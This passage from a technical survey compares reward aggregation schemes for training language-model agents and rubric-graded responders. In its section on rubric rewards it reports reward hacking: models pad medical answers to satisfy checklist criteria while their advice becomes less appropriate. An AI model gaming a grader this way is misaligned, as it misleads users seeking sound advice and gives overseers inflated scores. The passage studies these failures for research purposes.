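By the same standard, the increase from 30.98% to 57.33% after the cold start is too large to be this kind of noise, but its cause is uncertain.

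### Other limits of the experiment

Any advantage of the strict reward could come from grouping the requirements by dimension rather than multiplying the scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The results table also has a column for product category, which matches the completion column to two decimal places for all 20 models. Either the column repeats the completion rate by mistake, or every purchase by every model had the right type. The second is plausible because sharing two levels of the category path is enough for the full type factor. The loose scores are also consistent with it. If an order lists 4.5 attributes (the average for a product) and one or two options, the strict-trained single-turn model's other scores imply a loose score between 60 and 63 with a type factor of 1. The reported score is 62.5. In either case, the column can't show whether a bottleneck reward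 helps a model find the right kind of product.

At least one figure in ShopSimulator's comparison of existing models must be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed with 29.10% full success on multi-turn orders but an average strict score of 23.75. Every full success earns a strict reward of 1, so the average cannot be lower than the success rate. The results for the trained Qwen3-8B models don't have this problem.

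In the multi-turn scenarios, the completion rates also reflect the prompt's instruction to buy something before the limit. When these scenarios included customer profiles, completion was above 99.7% with both rewards, so the rates could hardly differ. A clearer test of whether a bottleneck reward makes a model more careful would let the agent decline to buy in a shop that sometimes has no suitable item.

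The experiment covers one model, one training algorithm (GRPO) and one Chinese-language shop. Wang and colleagues list the reliance on GRPO as a limitation. Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, the comparison between the strict and loose rewards could turn out differently under another algorithm.

### Replications and later shopping agents

No one seems to have repeated the comparison between the two rewards. FriendliAI's *qwen3.5 2b shopsimulator grpo rl500 1ep*, a model card for a 2-billion-parameter model, describes a separate training run in ShopSimulator. After a cold start on examples, the model fully succeeded on 10.5% of 200 test orders. GRPO training on 500 orders, with four rollouts each, raised this to 31.0%, with a completion rate of 91.5%. The run tested only one reward, and its scores aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues because it used a modified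 version of the shop with different prices.

The model card reports that rewards differed between rollouts in only 352 of the 500 groups, so the model learned nothing from comparing rollouts on the other 30% of orders, even after a cold start. It also reports that the trained model picked the right product on 40.0% of the test orders, 9 percentage points more than it fully completed. Some orders therefore failed on a remaining detail, such as an option, after the model had found the right product.

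The closest comparison outside shopping comes from *ToolRLA* (2026), a paper on agents that call software tools. It kept the GRPO procedure constant and changed how the reward for a correct call combines its parts, which include choosing the right tool and filling in its parameters. Adding these parts instead of multiplying them raised the error rate in tool calls from 15% to 22% and lowered the task completion rate by 8 points. The paper attributes this to the model learning to make up for choosing the wrong tool by filling in the parameters well. Multiplication prevents this kind of compensation, which is useless here because good parameters for the wrong tool achieve nothing, whereas a shoe in the wrong colour may still be of some use to a shopper. As in the first two ShopSimulator scenarios, the multiplicative reward improved both correctness and completion.

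Designers of later shopping agents have not settled on one kind of reward. *ChatShopBuddy* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate for an agent that gives shopping advice in conversation. An answer must first pass three checks: the recommended products fit the request, the text is relevant, and the descriptions match the actual products. Failing any of them blocks all further reward. An answer that passes can earn more for its structure and depth, and then for efficient tool use. Cheng and colleagues chose this order so that an eloquent answer with false claims could not score well. Their reward is a bottleneck for the essential requirements and a sum for the rest, which avoids multiplying many scores together.

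*Shopping Companion* (2026) instead adds three main reward components with equal weight, for the final result, the quality of individual tool calls and the correct output format. An agent can therefore earn some reward for well-formed calls that lead to the wrong product. *RealWorldShop* also adds its reward terms, but which terms apply depends on the task.

*E-GenRM* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a reward model, a language model trained to judge how well an agent handled a shopping task. Its training examples come from real shopping histories, and part of the training rewards it for choosing the better of several attempts and for making claims about individual criteria that the evidence supports. Such a model could give credit for navy when a customer who asked for blue would accept it, which text matching might not do. The model must still penalise a failed requirement by some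 amount, but that amount is now implicit in its preferences between imperfect purchases, so a designer can't read it from a formula.

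## Partial credit against all-or-nothing rewards in other agents

ShopSimulator's strict reward still gives a little credit for flawed purchases, but the reward Li and colleagues used to train their models in WebShop gives none. It is 10 for a purchase that meets every requirement and 0 for anything else, minus 0.1 for each action in an invalid format. They use WebShop's additive score only to evaluate the trained models.

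These models collect a good deal of partial credit anyway. With ordinary GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model fully succeeded on 71.61% of orders and averaged 83.35 out of 100 on the additive score, so its failed orders must have averaged about 41, even though training gave them no reward. The corresponding average for a 1.5-billion-parameter model is 51. An agent that looks for a perfect match seems to end up with something close when it fails. Li and colleagues also trained both models with four other methods, and at each size the method with the highest rate of full success also had the highest additive score.

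None of their models trained on the additive score, so the experiment can't show which reward works better. Comparing results across papers doesn't help either, because differences in the training set-up can evidently outweigh any effect of the reward. With GRPO, their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 71.6%, but a model of that size reached only 56.8% in the WebShop experiments by Yang and colleagues.

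When no rollout in a group makes a perfect purchase, only the small penalty for invalid actions can make the rewards differ. The model learns to format its actions properly from such a group, but it learns nothing about shopping.

Li and colleagues keep the strict reward and use a second model, the teacher, to supply successes that the model in training, the student, fails to produce. When all eight of the student's attempts at an order fail with the same reward, the teacher takes over at a late point in one of them. If the teacher completes the order perfectly, the software searches for the earliest point from which the student can finish alone. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's actions up to that point and the student's own successful ending.

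This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 71.61% to 79.69%, with standard deviations between runs of 4.70 and 2.92 points. The WebShop training covered 2,400 groups. The teacher tried to rescue 150 of them, succeeded in 29, and produced usable examples in 10. These examples contained fewer than two teacher actions on average. An eight-point gain seems large for ten examples, so part of it may be chance.

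### Exact and approximate tool calls

A single tool call has several requirements. To move a customer to another flight, an agent has to pick the right tool, fill in the right fields (say, booking number and new date) and enter the right value in each. A reward can give partial credit for a call that is approximately right, or give credit only when every part is right.

*ARC* (Tong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards for training Qwen3-8B as an agent that talks to users while it works. Every version of the reward adds together separate scores for well-formed output, the tool call and the reply to the user. A larger language model grades the reply.

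- The partial version gives credit for approximately correct tool calls.
- The exact version gives credit only if the tool, the field names and the values all match the reference.
- The gated version keeps exact matching, subtracts a point for a wrong call, and counts the reply only if the call is correct.

They tested the models on τ-bench and τ²-bench, where an agent must complete requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and, in τ²-bench, a telecom company. They also measured reasoning with two mathematics competitions and a set of science questions, instruction following with IFBench, and general helpfulness with Arena-Hard.

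| Reward | τ-bench | τ²-bench | Reasoning | IFBench | Arena-Hard | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 30.92 | 29.16 | 33.19 | 14.97 | 16.24 | 24.90 |
| Exact | 37.31 | 31.94 | 36.24 | 18.03 | 15.94 | 27.89 |
| Gated, with penalty | 43.93 | 36.49 | 29.60 | 16.33 | 13.57 | 27.98 |

Switching from partial to exact credit changed only the strictness of the reward, and it improved four of the five scores, including a gain of 6.4 points on τ-bench. Tong and colleagues describe credit for approximate calls as dense but noisy. In customer service, it also rewards useless calls, such as one that moves the wrong booking to the right date.

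The step from the exact to the gated reward added both a gate and a one-point penalty. Suppose an agent makes a wrong call and then writes a fluent reply that scores well with the grader. Under the exact reward it gets 1 for format, 0 for the call and 1 for the reply, for a total of 2. An agent that makes the right call but writes a useless reply also gets 2. Either the gate or the penalty alone would break the tie by lowering the first agent's total to 1, and together they lower it to 0. The experiment therefore doesn't show which change produced the further gain of 6.6 points on τ-bench.

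The model trained with the gated reward scored 6.6 points lower on the reasoning tests. The reinforcement learning used only tool-use data, so these scores measure a side effect. All three rewards still produced averages above the 25.2 that the original Qwen3-8B scores with its thinking mode off. But in the overall mean, the loss almost exactly cancels the gain on customer service, so the gated reward is better only for someone who specifically wants a tool-using agent. Tong and colleagues wanted one, and chose the gated reward for their main experiments.

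Their results are also a reason to be cautious about differences of this size. They report one figure per reward, with no spread between training runs. In another experiment, they kept the gated reward but changed the model that grades the replies. The trained agent scored 43.93 on τ-bench with a grader of 235 billion parameters, 35.22 with one of 122 billion and 25.69 with one of 27 billion. Scores varied by 18 points across graders, compared with 13 points between the loosest and the strictest reward.

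### When credit for parts of a call helps

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, a paper from IBM Research, take nearly the opposite approach. Their reward for tool-using agents is a weighted sum with partial credit at several levels:

- Validity (weight 0.5) gives each call a third of a point for naming an existing tool, a third for supplying the required fields with the right types of value, and a third for running without an error.
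- Coverage (0.5) is the share of required steps that the agent carries out in the right order. A step counts only if the call includes all the fields of the reference call.
- The tool-name bonus (0.2) is the share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution, whatever the arguments.
- The value bonus (0.1) is the share of correct values in the calls that already match a required step.
- A penalty (0.15) applies to excess calls, because coverage alone rewards an agent for trying everything, as recall did in ASTRA. The budget is one and a half times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up, so a task that needs four calls allows six.

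Abdelaziz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the full reward and on versions that each leave out one part. T-Eval, the third benchmark in the table, tests separate skills such as planning and choosing a tool.

| Change to the reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| No coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| No tool-name bonus | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
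| No value bonus | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| No penalty for excess calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty from the first excess call | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

The tool-name bonus is very lenient, since it rewards a call even if every argument is wrong. Training without it lowered the BFCL score by 6 points. Abdelaziz and colleagues added the bonus after pilot runs in which the model rarely earned any reward for coverage, because it learned to write valid calls long before it reliably picked the right tools.

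Tong and colleagues, however, did better without credit for approximate calls. The models' starting points explain some of the difference. Tong and colleagues' model had already learned from 57,900 examples, more than half of them on tool use, before reinforcement learning began. It could presumably find the right tool often enough for an exact reward to vary between rollouts. Abdelaziz and colleagues started from a smaller model without this preparation. They also added their bonus to rewards for the rest of the call, whereas Tong and colleagues replaced exact matching with approximate matching.

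Much of the remaining conflict disappears on τ²-bench, the only benchmark that both papers use. Exact matching beat partial matching there by 2.8 points. Leaving out the validity reward, which is mostly credit for half-correct calls, raised the score by 2.1 points, and leaving out the tool-name bonus lowered it by only 0.8. τ²-bench scores depended most on the bonus for correct values. Credit for getting part of a call right therefore seems to help agents write plausible sequences of calls more than it helps them complete a customer's request. This reading is tentative because each version was trained only once.

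The penalty for excess calls can be too strict. Applying it from the first excess call did worse than having no penalty on both BFCL and τ²-bench, probably because it also discourages calls that gather information the agent needs.

None of these versions is an all-or-nothing reward, so the comparisons don't test partial credit against having none. Removing one part of a sum also raises the relative weight of the remaining parts, so the comparisons show which kinds of partial credit were useful in this mixture.

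### Partial credit first, strict scoring later

If partial credit mainly helps models that rarely succeed, a trainer could start with it and drop it later. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RISK* with a browser agent for a payments company. The agent looks up information about online merchants and checks whether their websites are genuine. At each step it sees a web page and writes a short list of actions, such as typing a name into the search box and clicking a button.

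Their stepwise reward is the share of actions in the list that are correct, so two correct actions out of three earn 0.67. Their binary reward is a single 1 or 0 for the whole list. Chen and colleagues used the stepwise reward for the first of six passes through the training data and the binary reward for the other five. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, had first learned from recorded examples.

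| Reward during training | Single steps correct | Whole tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Binary throughout | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Stepwise, then binary | 88.3% | 82.8% |

Training with the stepwise reward throughout did no better than training with the binary reward throughout. The model improved faster at first with the stepwise reward, but Chen and colleagues think it then got stuck earning partial rewards, an effect they call "inertia".

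This is one of the cleaner comparisons because only the scoring of the action list changed, but the differences are small. With the staged reward, the agent succeeded on about five more of the 802 single steps and about seven more of the 320 whole tasks.

Another row of the same ablation indicates how much these scores can vary for no good reason. Chen and colleagues also multiply the accuracy reward by a weight that rises from about 0.7 at the first step of a task to almost 1 at the last, to emphasise the later steps. All eight rollouts in a group respond to the same step, so they have the same weight, and GRPO's normalisation removes it. The weight can matter only when some of the eight have a formatting error, which earlier training had made rare, so it should have almost no effect. Yet adding it appears to improve the single-step score by 0.6 points, as much as staging does, and the whole-task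 score by 1.2 points, about half as much as staging does.

The binary reward also accepts partly correct lists, since it counts a list as correct if its overlap with the reference, measured by F1, is above 0.5. A mostly correct list can therefore earn the full reward in the binary stage but only part of it in the stepwise stage. When the list has just one action, which is common for steps like opening a search page, the two rewards are the same. The experiment supports starting with finer scoring and finishing with coarser scoring, but it doesn't quite test moving from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards.

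### Tasks with dozens of answers

An all-or-nothing reward becomes harder to use as the number of requirements grows. In *WebLeaper*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2025) train agents to collect long lists of facts from the web. One task is to find which writers have won both the Nobel Prize in Literature and the Booker Prize. The agent has to find the winners of each prize and compare the lists, and the reward counts these intermediate names as well as the final ones. A task can involve dozens of people, places and dates, which Tao and colleagues call entities.

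Suppose a task has 40 entities and an agent finds each one 90% of the time, independently. It finds all 40 in only 1.5% of attempts ($0.9^{40}$), so a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one full success about 11% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the other 89% of groups would give GRPO no training signal, even though the agent is already good at the task.

Scoring errors multiply in the same way. If the software wrongly rejects 2% of correct entities, for instance by not recognising "USA" as "United States", a perfect list of 40 earns an all-or-nothing reward only 45% of the time. An average reward for the same list would drop by two points out of a hundred.

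Tao and colleagues replaced the binary reward with an F-score over entities. Let $U$ be the set of required entities, $V$ the set that the agent found, and $\text{sim}(u, v)$ a similarity between 0 and 1 for a required entity $u$ and a found entity $v$. Recall is the average, over the required entities, of the similarity to the best match among those found. Precision is the average, over the found entities, of the similarity to the best match among those required:

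$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{u \in U}\max_{v \in V} \text{sim}(u, v)}{|U|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{v \in V}\max_{u \in U} \text{sim}(u, v)}{|V|}$$

The way the software computes the similarity depends on the type of entity. It compares names of people almost letter by letter, while a language model may judge more abstract items. The reward combines the two quantities as

$$(1+\omega^2)\,\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\omega^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

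where $\omega$ above 1 favours recall and $\omega$ below 1 favours precision.

This reward works like an average across entities, since a missing entity lowers recall only by its share and finding another makes up for it. But it works like a bottleneck across precision and recall because, as with ASTRA's F1, a high recall can't make up for a low precision. With $\omega = 1$, an agent that returns 30 names, 27 of them among the 40 required, has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.675, and gets a reward of 0.77. One that pads its list with guesses, returning 100 names that include 38 of the 40, has a recall of 0.95 but a precision of 0.38, and gets only 0.54.

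Only about 500 of the training tasks used this reward. Tasks from older collections kept their original rewards, which were often binary. Training stopped after 135 steps, when the team ran out of web access. The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning. WideSearch requires the agent to find a large set of items, while the other three tests mostly require a single answer.

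| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, correct answers | 37.8% | 38.8% |
| GAIA, correct answers | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| xbench-DeepSearch, correct answers | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| WideSearch, F-score over single items | 45.4 | 48.5 |
| WideSearch, F-score over rows | 23.0 | 31.0 |
| WideSearch, everything correct | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Scores rose on every test, but Tao and colleagues did not train a model with a binary reward on the same tasks, so the gains may come from reinforcement learning in general. The WideSearch results do show how much partial and full success can differ on long lists. After training, the agent's F-score on single items was nearly 50, but it got everything right on only 4% of tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored similarly, with 52.6 on single items and 4.5% full success. At that level, an agent would rarely receive an all-or-nothing reward, which supports the choice of the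 F-score even without a direct comparison.

### Weighting the criteria that most attempts miss

Partial credit has the opposite problem once a model does most things right. *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on office work that spans several programs. An agent might have to find overdue tickets in a database, look up the prescribed response in a manual, and notify the managers and customers. The software checks each task against a list of criteria, such as whether the right person received an email. After learning from successful examples, the model met most of the easy criteria, so its average score was high and hard to raise. But it often failed to complete the whole task.

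Their reward gives more weight to criteria that few rollouts in the group meet. Let $p_j$ be the share of the group's rollouts that meet criterion $j$, and let $b_{ij}$ be 1 if rollout $i$ meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward for rollout $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j b_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \lambda + (1 - p_j)$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$, so that every criterion keeps some weight.

Suppose a task has four criteria and the model attempts it eight times. Every rollout meets the first two criteria, six meet the third and one meets the fourth. The weights are then 0.01, 0.01, 0.26 and 0.885. If the rollout that meets the fourth criterion also meets the others, the rewards and advantages are as follows.

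| Criteria met | Rollouts | Plain average: reward | Advantage | Reweighted: reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1.00 | +1.88 | 1.00 | +2.50 | +2.65 |
| All but the fourth | 5 | 0.75 | +0.21 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| Only the first two | 2 | 0.50 | −1.46 | 0.02 | −0.91 | −0.38 |

Training on the plain average makes the five nearly complete rollouts more likely, while training with the new weights makes them slightly less likely, as an all-or-nothing reward would. Unlike the all-or-nothing reward, the new weights still give them a higher reward than the two rollouts that achieved less.

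Within a group, this rule is a weighted sum, so a rollout can still make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. However, the weights depend on the whole group and shift toward the criterion with the lowest average score. The rule therefore comes close to the other meaning of "raising the weakest score", which is raising the lowest average score rather than the lowest score within each rollout. It does this separately for each task, using eight rollouts at a time.

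The weights also change automatically as the model improves, so developers don't need to choose when to switch rewards, as Chen and colleagues had to for their browser agent. Early on, when a model meets one criterion in one of eight rollouts and another in two of eight, the weights are 0.885 and 0.76, and the reward is close to a plain average. Once the model meets the first criterion in seven of eight rollouts but the second still in only two, the weights are 0.135 and 0.76.

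The formula has two weaknesses. It gives the largest weight to a criterion that no rollout meets, though the model learns nothing from that criterion. It may also give a large weight to a criterion with a faulty check, because it doesn't distinguish criteria that are hard to meet from those the software seldom recognises as met.

Only the team's comparison of training with and without the new weights is relevant to the aggregation rule, and the team reports that the weights "can yield more stable gains". The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 9.17 points over the original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on eight benchmarks. The team credits most of that improvement to the earlier training on 3,000 successful examples. Reinforcement learning with the reweighted reward added 1.2 points on average.

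For four of the benchmarks, *CompoWorld* also gives results for a model that learned from 3,000 examples without any reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Examples only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.91 | 47.71 |
| DeepPlanning | 35.02 | 35.21 |
| AutomationBench | 32.67 | 32.33 |
| τ³-Banking | 17.87 | 16.49 |

Most of the gain across these four benchmarks comes from SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can use written instructions for particular jobs. AutomationBench is closest to the training tasks because it consists of business processes that run across several applications. Its main score counts only tasks the agent completes in full. The final model earned 72.7% of the partial credit there and completed 32.33% of the tasks. Training with a reward meant to close that gap left the completion rate about the same as it was after training on examples.

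## What happens when checklist criteria are added up

Software can check whether an email reached the right person, as in CompoWorld, but not whether medical advice is sound. For open-ended answers, developers therefore write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a second language model, the judge, marks which criteria a response meets. A formula then turns these verdicts into a reward. A rubric may have thirty criteria, some much easier to meet than others, and the judge makes mistakes.

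### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric of about seven criteria. Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted sum

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

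Essential criteria weigh 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall weighs 0.9.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. The seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's figures and recommends the full 780 meets one essential and one important criterion, so it scores 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. An answer that gives the right dose and nothing else scores 1/5.3 = 0.19. The weighted sum ranks the dangerous answer above the terse correct one.

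Gunjal and colleagues tested an alternative in which the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential", and gives the response one overall rating from 1 to 10, so no fixed formula determines how many minor points can make up for a major failure. They report the best results with this overall rating and describe fixed weighted sums as sometimes brittle. Their main medical test, HealthBench, consists of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. However, it also adds up criteria, so a model can raise its score by covering more of them.

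### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether a higher score of this kind means better advice. The study trained separate Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt for 300 steps. It repeated the main runs three times.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as judge, gave the medical models two scores. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

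Training the smaller model on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early; in repeat runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

The trained model's answers were also about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters, well over a thousand words. Two physician criteria applied. The answer should recommend care with suitable urgency without burying the referral in text, and it should either ask for the missing details or explain what to do in the likely cases. The judge found that the answer met neither criterion.

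The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and rescored them to see what the reward encourages. The table shows the change in the weighted sum, on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add relevant material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the checklist without explaining it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
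| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |

Deleting the key advice from a response changes the reward no more than a paraphrase does, while padding raises it considerably. A weighted sum doesn't account for how hard each criterion is to meet, so a reminder to drink water, which the model can already write, can add as much to the reward as a correct judgement about whether the patient needs an ambulance.

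On a broader measure of appropriateness, used to compare all four domains, training on the weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. An answer can meet many medical criteria just by mentioning something. Scientific criteria more often require a derivation, and in 195 of 300 cases naming an item left the reward unchanged. The study gives no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

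### Length, judge and weights

The next table gives the medical results for the smaller model. Each row is an average over three training runs, except the row for the untrained model.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
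| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Criteria grouped and rewritten | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| The same, with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| The same, with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

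Length alone doesn't explain the loss. Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point. The revised weights didn't help either, although they tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests.

Other judges confirmed the direction of the change but not its size. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the model trained on the weighted sum 14.4. A judge from the same family as the one used in training gave them closer scores, 78.0 and 69.8. Two judges that compared medical answers without seeing any rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they reached a stable decision.

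The training data also can't be the whole cause. A model trained to imitate ready-made answers from the same collection, each the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as the best reward-trained models. Imitation did better than every reward in the table on this medical test, though it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points.

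The row with one added criterion complicates the study's claim that aggregation is the cause. The new criterion requires the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it has the same weight as an average group of criteria. Adding it to the weighted sum recovered almost as much appropriateness as grouping the criteria did, so part of the problem was that the original rubrics did not penalize padding. The team left this criterion out of its method because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria.

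### All-or-nothing within groups, additive across them

The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In an emergency, these might be ruling out danger, arranging tests and deciding where the patient should go. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and let $W_k$ be the total weight of the criteria in group $k$. The reward is

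$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in \text{group } k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Failing one criterion loses all the credit for its group but doesn't affect the other groups. The rule therefore acts as a bottleneck within each group and an average across groups. ShopSimulator's strict reward does the reverse, averaging within each dimension and multiplying across dimensions.

A language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict per group. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that voids the credit for that group only, such as delaying urgent care.

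For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combines 32 criteria into four weighted groups: recognising the emergency (59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the likely tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer that never recommends urgent care but satisfies the other three groups earns 174/233 = 0.75, so good explanations can still make up for missing the most urgent point.

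Grouping mainly stops padding from raising the reward. With the original wording, it changed the effect of naming an item on the reward from +7.3 to −0.3. Deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, or by 2.2 with ProRubric's rewritten groups. One likely reason is that many of the untrained model's groups had already failed, so the deletion couldn't lower their scores any further.

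None of the successful versions has the judge score each criterion separately and a formula add up the scores. Strictness doesn't seem to be what helped, because giving each group of criteria partial credit on a four-level scale worked about as well as a yes-or-no verdict, and so did one overall rating of the response. The version with a single group, which gives an all-or-nothing reward on the entire checklist, matched the others on appropriateness, even though about two-thirds of its GRPO groups had identical rewards and so gave no training signal. Its coverage was 1.5 points lower than ProRubric's.

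Every reward-trained model in the table still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model. With ProRubric, the reply to the parent of the feverish baby fell to 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria, but the ProRubric model's answers overall were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Adding material can still complete another group of criteria. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording of the criteria mattered there too.

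### Equal weights and unequal influence

Some rewards replace the judge's yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score that reflects how sure the judge is. The score is the log probability that the judge answers "Yes" minus the log probability that it answers "No". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that adding up these scores gives criteria unequal influence even when their weights are equal.

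A criterion's reward gain is the average score of the responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If a judge is very confident about whether a response contains a greeting but hesitant about whether its argument is convincing, the greeting criterion has a larger gain and affects the total more.

Suppose that response A meets two of three criteria and response B meets only the third.

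| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw scores | 4 | 3 | −4 | 1.00 |
| B, raw scores | −3 | −4 | 14 | 2.33 |
| A, clipped | 4 | 3 | −4 | 1.00 |
| B, clipped | −3 | −4 | 4 | −1.00 |

The gains are 7, 7 and 18, so B wins on raw scores because of one very confident verdict. Fan and colleagues divide the gap between two rewards into three parts. The first is what the gap would be if every criterion had the average gain of 10.67, which would put A ahead by 10.67/3 = 3.56. The second is the effect of the unequal gains, which takes away 4.89 and leaves A behind by 1.33. The third accounts for scores that differ from the judge's usual score for a met or unmet criterion, and is zero in this example.

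Their remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores in three steps.

1. It sorts all the scores in the group, here −4, −4, −3, 3, 4 and 14.
2. It tries every split into a low and a high cluster, and chooses the one with the smallest total distance between the scores and the median of their cluster. Here the clusters are (−4, −4, −3) and (3, 4, 14), with medians −4 and 4.
3. It replaces any score below the lower median or above the upper one with that median, then averages as before.

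The 14 becomes 4, and A leads by 2 points. The gains are now 7, 7 and 8. The method requires no labels or hand-set thresholds, and it computes a new range for every group of rollouts.

Making all the gains exactly equal made the rankings worse. With a 7-billion-parameter judge on the PointRubric dataset, it lowered the share of groups in the correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the calculation used the true labels. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies its random errors. Clipping raised the share from 75.3% to 77.2%, and switching to a better judge without clipping raised it to 84.9%.

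The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with GRPO and tested it on WritingBench, where it had scored 43.3 before training. Over three runs, it averaged 45.8 after training with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipping, and the runs varied by less than half a point. Fan and colleagues did not train with yes-or-no verdicts.

The reward is still an average after clipping. Clipping stops one confident verdict from outweighing several others, but meeting two easy criteria still makes up for missing a vital one. The ranking tests can't show whether this is a problem, because the better response in these tests is by definition the one that meets more criteria. Writing was also the one domain in which the plain weighted sum improved appropriateness.

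### Strict and fractional rewards for following instructions

Rubrics also suit prompts with several instructions, such as a format, a tone and a word limit. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) averages the scores for all constraints. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check whether a response meets every constraint on length, format and keywords, and a judge to check whether it meets all the others. It can then average or multiply the two results. The average has the same structure as ProRubric with two groups.

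He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a judge they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Their benchmark has 1,645 conversations with expert-written criteria, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion for its conversation.

| Reward | Score on AdvancedIF |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 58.1% |
| Mixture of the two | 55.7% |
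| Share of criteria met | 53.6% |

The 4.5-point gap between the strict and the fractional reward is larger than the choice of test conversations would usually produce, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. But the test favours the strict reward, because that reward is based on exactly what the benchmark counts. The test doesn't show which reward leads to a higher share of criteria met.

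Weaker models also gain far less from an all-or-nothing reward, because more of their groups contain no success. He et al. report a total gain of 6.7 points from their method, which implies that their model already passed about half of the test conversations before training. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), by contrast, the untrained model met every constraint on fewer than 10% of prompts at the fourth of six difficulty levels, which are set by the number of constraints.

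Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, keep the all-or-nothing reward but change the instruction. Suppose a prompt asks for a letter in French, under 100 words, with three bullet points, and the response lacks only the bullet points. The software creates a second prompt that asks only for French and the word limit. The same response gets a reward of 1 under this prompt and still gets 0 under the original. The model therefore gets credit for the requirements it met, and the contrast between the two prompts indicates which one it missed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replaying such a response may not teach the model how to meet the full instruction.

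### When the judge is wrong

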